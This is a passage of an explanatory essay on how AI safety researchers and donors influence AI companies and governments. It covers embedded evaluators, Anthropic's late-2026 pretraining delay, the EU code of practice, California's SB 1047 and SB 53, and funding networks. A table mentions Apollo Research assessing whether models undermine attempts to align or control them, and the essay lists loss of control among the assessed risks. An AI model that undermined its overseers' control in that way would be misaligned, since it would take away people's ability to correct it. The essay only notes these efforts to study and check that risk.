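Besides the accident, a competitor's pledge and a White House accord may have influenced OpenAI's decision. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge with a similar one on 12 September. Under the White House accord, companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presented its programme as a way of keeping that promise.

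The resulting arrangements differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 13 November 2026 |
| Length | ongoing | four months | six weeks |
| Subject | the company's risks in general | whether models undermine attempts to align or control them | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
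| Access | close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | limited to agreed areas | on site, limited to the agreed review |
| Publication | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays | the same |

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

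METR's first long assessment under such terms began on 12 August, before Amodei made his promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

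Readers know about the redactions because METR had negotiated the right to disclose them. METR could also say, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), whether its findings depended on hidden material. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points to a difference between two versions of the August report, which the public would not have learned of without an outside reader. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in the private version that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

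Critics thought that OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo is allowed to tell the public what limits it worked under.

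*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and that an accountant with similar social ties to a client would have to step aside. METR acknowledges the ties. Its November reports show that it will publish conclusions a company might not like, but unlike a bank supervisor, it can't order a company to change. So far, METR's access has more clearly changed what the public knows about Anthropic than what Anthropic researches.

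### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, to improve their security and alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved. For 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving later ones.

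The timing is consistent with influence by safety-minded people. In their July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic cited the statement in early September when it promised to say more about pacing. Amodei then borrowed the statement's title for both of his essays.

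However, Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed the statement themselves, so the employees did not have to win over a reluctant boss. The statement may have changed the founders' minds, or it may only have given them a convenient way to announce what they already thought. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) records the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Anthropic's delay partly answers that complaint.

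The delay may have other explanations. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and its reputation among safety researchers was suffering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The shares rose by about 7% after Anthropic announced the delay. Anthropic had also already paused releases because of its filters, so a new model might not have earned much money at first. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. Altman, by contrast, had said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

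Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who model how AI might speed up its own development, put the effect much lower:

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
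| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | automation of nearly all office work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the law | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the law | automation of nearly all office work | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The delay has so little effect because only the pretraining run waits. Researchers carry on with their experiments, so much of their progress will be ready when the run starts. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model.

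Gould and Bostock (2026) reached a similar result for the waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimating that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this isn't independent confirmation. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two", but even the 60-day wait would add only about a third of a year.

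Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they measure different things. A six-week delay may lose a company customers if its competitors don't wait, yet barely change when somebody builds a dangerous system. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune in September that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify, not one-off decisions.

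The transfer of staff probably affects what Anthropic researches more than the delay does. People who used to make models more capable, including some of the company's most senior specialists, will now work on safety, and Anthropic says the earlier transfers have no end date. If they are still working on safety in a year, that will be better evidence of a change in priorities than anything that happened in January.

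### How companies shape safety research

Companies also influence researchers, most directly by reviewing their employees' papers before publication. In 2020 managers at Google told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its work on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. She objected and lost her job. Google said the paper ignored relevant research and had reached reviewers too late. Reuters then reported that Google had asked researchers to "strike a positive tone" in other papers on sensitive topics.

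A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, had felt fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspected that this would be harder now.

Companies have legitimate reasons to review papers, since a result may reveal a trade secret or a weakness that attackers could exploit before anyone fixes it. Those reasons apply to good news as well as bad, but former OpenAI staff complain that bad news faced a higher bar. Outsiders can't measure the effect from what the company publishes, because the papers that would show it are missing. Former staff also say that the review puts people off some projects, which satisfies the second test, though a few anonymous accounts can't show how common this is.

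Pay and computing power also influence what researchers work on, though less visibly. Researchers who join a company for the salary or the hardware tend to work on that company's models and on problems its managers recognise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received that much and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders resigned. Researchers at non-profits also depend on the companies, because they can study the newest models only on the terms a company offers, and some take company-linked grants.

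Safety-washing is hard to prove because it depends on a company's motive. It is easier to assess how much a company gives up for a safety measure and whether outsiders can check it. Amodei's promise of access for evaluators does fairly well on both counts, since METR later published an awkward finding. A pledge to "prioritise safety" does not require the company to give up anything, and nobody can check it. Anthropic's six-week delay lies somewhere in between. Earlier in 2026, when Anthropic called for a global means of slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't believe the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The delay is longer than he would have predicted, but far too short for his critics at Anthropic to prove him wrong.

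Research can also amount to safety-washing without anyone intending it. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models scored better. A company can therefore report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model.

### Companies founded by people worried about AI

The field's greatest influence on AI companies may have been helping to create them. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through a conference run by the Singularity Institute. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Elon Musk backed OpenAI in 2015 partly because he didn't trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, to develop AI safely. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded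 Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that took the dangers more seriously.

The timing, stated reasons and route are clearer here than in any other case. The fourth test is harder to meet, because others might have built the same technology a little later. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017, and Google had its own chatbot before ChatGPT came out but was in no hurry to release it. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers declared an emergency, and the company announced a competing product within about ten weeks. It seems unlikely that the race would have started when it did without OpenAI.

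Anthropic's founders tried to avoid starting a race. The company says it had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back. ChatGPT came out that November, so this restraint delayed a race by a few months at most, and Anthropic released its own chatbot the following March. By October 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by arguing that the risk depends on how people build AI, so careful people should be among the builders. He calls the strategy a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI published a safety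 framework three months after Anthropic did, and Altman promised access for evaluators soon after Amodei did.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and draws its competitors into both. That is not worth it if the best practices are still inadequate, as he thinks they are. He also argues that a company in second place could set a good example, which Amodei partly concedes.

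Supporters can also point out that safety teams at these companies work on the newest models, and that some of the research they publish helps everyone. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, many of these researchers might have worked at Google, or at universities with much weaker models to study. They would have had less to learn from, but perhaps more time to do their research.

The main dispute is over how much that time was worth. In September Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. If he is right, rapid progress in the early years took away little useful preparation time and gave safety researchers something worth studying. But governments also needed those years to write laws and negotiate with one another. The argument also works only if companies slow down once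 their models become dangerous. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six weeks have gained two or three days.

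## Influence on public policy

Google ruled out AI weapons in 2018 and dropped the promise in 2025. A law would have been harder to drop and would have bound Google's competitors too. This is why many AI safety researchers try to influence governments, although legislators also listen to companies, voters and allies. Timing, stated reasons and a traceable route from researchers to the decision help to show influence on a law, as they do for a company's policy. But many more people shape a law, so other explanations are harder to rule out.

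### Routes into government

Testifying to legislators is the quickest way for computer scientists to influence policy. In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee how they thought Congress should regulate AI. A hearing puts a scientist's views on the record, but legislators choose the witnesses and can pick people who already agree with them.

Fellowships give researchers more time with officials, as do secondments, in which an organisation lends a member of staff to another. GovAI lent people to Britain's science department and to the OECD in 2025. Its three-month fellowship, which trains people for careers in AI policy, drew 18,000 applications that year, nearly double the year before. GovAI accepted fewer than one applicant in 200, though its annual report gives the number of fellows as both 74 and 81. People from its programmes went on to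 the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, though that includes jobs at companies and think tanks.

Researchers can also help write technical rules. Legislators often pass a broad duty, such as assessing serious risks, and leave the details to specialists. Whoever drafts those details can have a lot of influence with little publicity.

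Campaigners work from outside government through open letters, opinion polls and press coverage, and most of this work needs funding. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that advises senior officials, for polling and communications. It also gave $301,600 to Future Matters in Berlin, which coordinates about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model, dozens of groups had each prepared their own response, and some contradicted one another in public.

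### The letter on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, as an armed quadcopter could if it searched a town for people matching a description. The term excludes drones whose pilots choose every target remotely. In July 2015 Russell presented an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) names Yann LeCun, Stephen Hawking and the team at DeepMind among the signatories.

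An open letter on autonomous weapons argued that they would spread more easily than nuclear weapons because they need no rare or expensive materials. It warned that if one major power developed them, others would follow, and the weapons would eventually reach terrorists and dictators. Nearly 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed the letter, along with more than 17,000 other people.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along". Those talks were already under way, so the letter can't have put the subject on the UN's agenda. Human rights and disarmament groups had started a campaign against "killer robots" in 2013, and governments first discussed the weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch (2015)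 describes a second meeting in April 2015, three months before the letter, with diplomats and military experts from more than 90 countries. Russell told them that AI researchers were beginning to see such weapons as a threat to their field's reputation.

More than eleven years later, there is still no ban. In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva to review it, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons.

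The members gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this significant progress, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons is broad. JURIST describes 98 states as supporting one or being open to negotiating one, while the campaign Stop Killer Robots counts all 98 as supporters in its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Those states could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That would avoid the American and Russian vetoes, but the treaty would not bind either country.

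The researchers' letter may have brought the talks publicity and made it harder to dismiss the campaigners as people who didn't understand the technology. But it is not evidence that researchers got a proposal adopted or set a new agenda, and nobody has shown that it changed a government's position.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park is better evidence of influence on the agenda. The open letter of that March had called for capable regulators and public funding for safety research, as well as a pause. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, the same month as the one-sentence statement on extinction, and announced the summit in June. At the summit, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic,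 harm.

The British government also set up an institute to test advanced models. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already urged governments to build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do. In 2023 Sunak put £100 million into a taskforce for this purpose. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who led it, had just published an essay warning about a race to "God-like AI". Bengio and Paul Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board. At the summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the American government announced an institute of its own.

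Sunak's decision to set up a laboratory for testing catastrophic AI risks comes close to the adoption of a specific proposal, and the proposal's route from researchers to government can be traced. The main rival explanation is that ChatGPT had made AI a subject any prime minister would have had to address. Sunak also wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit, and a summit on a subject no other country had claimed gave him one. These motives explain why he acted but not why he chose a laboratory over, say, a fund for retraining workers, and the researchers' influence is most visible in that choice.

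Computer scientists had much less success in getting governments to constrain companies. No government imposed the pause on AI development that some had called for, and Rishi Sunak said before the 2023 AI Safety Summit that Britain would not rush to regulate. Britain's AI safety institute has no legal power to see a model before its release, so it depends on the companies' cooperation.

The American and British governments later moved away from the word "safety". At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not deal with free speech. In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).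 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes CAISI as the founder of the international network of institutes in November 2024, seven months before the American institute took that name.

The work has changed less than the names. Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, which is close to what it was already doing. In April 2026 it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST, and it has agreed to help the federal procurement agency evaluate AI that the government may buy. The British institute also still tests models. Founders Pledge thinks political support for the institute has weakened under the current government and that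 ministers could dismantle it quickly. It wrote this while explaining a grant to defend the institute, so it had a reason to stress the threat.

In 2025 President Trump's administration removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2026 he ordered the government to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release, with developers to give agencies up to 30 days of early access. Founders Pledge takes the order as proof that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond "whatever the politics". If that is right, campaigners deserve less credit for getting governments' attention. They would mainly influence how well governments respond, for example by having tests and trained staff ready when ministers ask for them.

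### The European code of practice

Scientists have been most directly involved in writing rules in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves most of the detail on how to do so to a code of practice. The European Commission chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups took part. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on how companies should govern risk internally.

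The experts published three drafts before the final code appeared in July 2025, about two months late. Under its safety chapter, a company must write a safety framework that includes the level of risk it will accept. It must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and report serious incidents.

The code thus turned the voluntary frameworks that METR had promoted to companies into the standard way to comply with a law. This is a clear case of a specific proposal moving from researchers, through companies, into public policy. The companies' own practice is therefore a rival explanation for the code's text, since officials could hardly have ignored documents that the biggest developers had already written.

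The scientists who wrote the code had less influence over whether Europe would regulate these models, because elected governments and members of the European Parliament settled that question before the writing began. The Commission's original proposal in 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute was among those who argued for adding them, but ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations and made the gap obvious. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried unsuccessfully to replace binding rules with self-regulation, partly to protect European start-ups.

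Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act without signing its code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The legal duties took effect in August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

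The regulator still needs tests that show whether a company has complied. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, but in mid-2026 Google was the only major company that formally tracked it in its safety framework. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 to develop manipulation tests for a group working with the AI Office, and gave Apart Research $200,000 for related work. The Office gets expertise it lacks, but private donors are paying for part of a public regulator's work. For anyone worried about donors' influence, these grants merit as much scrutiny as open letters, because a test largely determines what counts as a violation.

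### California's two bills

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, so researchers helped to design the bill as well as comment on it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill also by Wiener.

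| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | write one and follow it | publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | every year, from 2026 | not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | required | not required |
| Serious incidents | report within 72 hours | report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
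| Whistleblowers | protected | protected |
| Penalties | lawsuits over catastrophic harm or an imminent threat of it | fines of up to $1 million per violation |

AI researchers disagreed about the first bill. Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it. They argued that it required companies to do little more than they had already promised. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and LeCun opposed it. They feared that developers would stop releasing models for anyone to download and modify if courts could hold them responsible for what other people did with those models. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

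Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, saying that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. This objection to the bill's threshold was reasonable, though the later law also uses the scale of training to decide which developers it covers. Newsom had also heard from technology companies and from prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi, who worried about California's most valuable industry, so his stated reason is weak evidence of which argument persuaded him.

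On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to help the state develop better rules. Their group's report, published in June 2025, recommended public disclosure of safety information, protection for whistleblowers, an incident reporting system and more outside checks. Wiener used the report to revise SB 53. The law that Newsom signed includes the first three recommendations but does not require companies to hire outside auditors.

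The 2024 bill was not adopted, but it changed the policy agenda because the fight over it led directly to the expert group. The 2025 law adopted specific proposals, and their route into law is unusually easy to trace. It was a qualified victory for the researchers who had supported the first bill. One of that bill's best-known opponents helped lead the report behind the 2025 law, and the provisions that survived mostly cover what large companies were already doing voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the law. Its main effect may be to stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety plans, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened theirs.

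SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York has passed a similar law. GovAI planned to spend part of 2026 studying how companies could comply with both laws and the European rules.

The federal government has tried to stop states from making such laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order also put some states' broadband money at risk and directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules. Only Congress or the courts can displace a state law, so the main danger to SB 53 is a weaker federal law that replaces it.

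### A data standard for test results

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 people who study how to test AI, has worked on the problem that two laboratories can give the same model the same test and get different scores. For example, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a widely used test of general knowledge according to one source and 48.8 according to another. The two had used different software to run the test and mark the answers.

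*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for recording results from tests of AI models. Each record shows who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used, and how to interpret the score. The score needs explaining because 0.31 is a good result on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but a poor one on many programming tests. A record can also include every question and answer. If two results conflict, the database keeps both so users can look for the reason.

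The format came out of a workshop in December 2024. Its designers collected detailed feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110 more. They included a field only if someone already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and others could be expected to supply it. People can leave fields blank, because a stricter standard would have excluded most existing results. About 98% of the results in the database don't identify the service or software that ran the model. By mid-2026 the database covered more than 22,000 models, and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the cost of repeating its tests at up to $370,000.

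EvalEval hopes to influence public policy, among other things, and Founders Pledge reports that CAISI has adopted the format. If so, this is the clearest example, of these cases, of a government body adopting a specific proposal from researchers. Hardly anyone had a reason to oppose the format, and it had no established rival.

The evidence that CAISI adopted the format is thin, though. Founders Pledge had just given the coalition $63,000, so it had a reason to make the project sound successful. IBM Research's account doesn't mention CAISI, although IBM Research staff helped lead the work. "Adopted" could mean that CAISI publishes all its results in this format, or that a few of its engineers use it for their own files. Either would be useful, but neither would oblige a company to do anything. CAISI would presumably have stored its results some other way without the format, so the difference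 it makes is that other people can compare them more easily.

### Donors and the people they pay

In October 2023, *Politico* published the best-known criticism of the field's political influence. It reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal departments. Critics objected that one billionaire's foundation, with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying for staff who could shape Congress's first major AI laws, then under consideration. Donors can influence policy this way without instructing fellows. If a programme selects people who already worry about catastrophic risk, they will bring that worry to their work.

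Two months later *Politico* reported that staff at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had helped the White House draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which made companies report on their largest training runs. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Their role in the drafting is stronger evidence of influence than the fellowships, because it connects particular people to particular rules. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

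Similar links exist in Europe. GovAI, which lent staff to the British government and supplied a vice-chair for the EU code, names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview among its funders. Another vice-chair, Daniel Privitera, runs the KIRA Center in Berlin, which according to Manifund is a grantee of the foundation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund. A third, Nitarshan Rajkumar, helped set up the British institute while he was a government adviser, and by November 2025 was working on international policy at Anthropic. These links show how few people connect the funders, the experts, the regulators and the regulated, but they are not evidence that a donor or company dictated any part of the code.

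Horizon replied that the host offices choose and supervise their fellows, and that it does not tell fellows what to think about policy. Outside organisations have paid for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, because congressional offices have small budgets and few technical staff. Without fellows, those offices would rely more on lobbyists, who are also experts but have a much clearer financial interest. The licensing system for advanced AI that some senators proposed in 2023 never became law, which also counts against the idea of a takeover.

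These replies are fair but incomplete. Even if every fellow were scrupulous, a foundation that paid for half the AI specialists in a legislature would have influence that voters couldn't see. Disclosure rules help only a little. American lobbyists have to register and report what they spend, and private foundations must list their grants in tax filings. But advising an office from inside it isn't legally lobbying, and a public charity can keep its donors' names private. As a simple improvement, every office could publish the names of its outside-funded staff, who pays them and which subjects they work on.

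Critics also argue that the field has drawn attention away from current harms. Before Bletchley, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other organisations complained to Sunak that the summit had shut out the people AI was affecting most. Changes made while the EU code was being drafted are better evidence for the critics' argument. An early draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory would have to assess, but the final list contains only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies have to consider fundamental rights only as a possible source of further risks.

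Defenders of the focus on catastrophic risk can point out that other parts of the AI Act deal with discrimination, for example in hiring and credit. In California, concern about catastrophe did not prevent Newsom from signing 17 other AI bills, on subjects such as sexual deepfakes and election fraud, in the weeks before he vetoed SB 1047. But seats at a summit and compulsory items in a code of practice are limited, so safety and ethics researchers can end up competing for them.

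The third charge is that safety rules serve large companies by burdening small competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it. The Californian bills fit this theory badly, since both targeted the largest developers and most of those developers opposed the first one. Licensing would fit it better, because a company with hundreds of lawyers can get a licence more easily than a start-up. Researchers can also have conflicts of interest. Dan Hendrycks, whose group sponsored SB 1047, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and might have gained from compulsory audits. He gave up his stake after critics pointed this out.

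The companies and investors who oppose such rules are also well funded. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law. GovAI, by comparison, spent $11.9 million in total that year.

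Whether industry outspends the safety field depends on which spending is counted. Coefficient Giving's planned commitments to AI safety for 2026 are far larger than the sum Leading the Future started with, but most of that money pays for research and training, not election advertisements. Some industry money also goes to supporters of stronger AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic, which such rules would regulate, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want them. That was more than GovAI spent in all of 2025.
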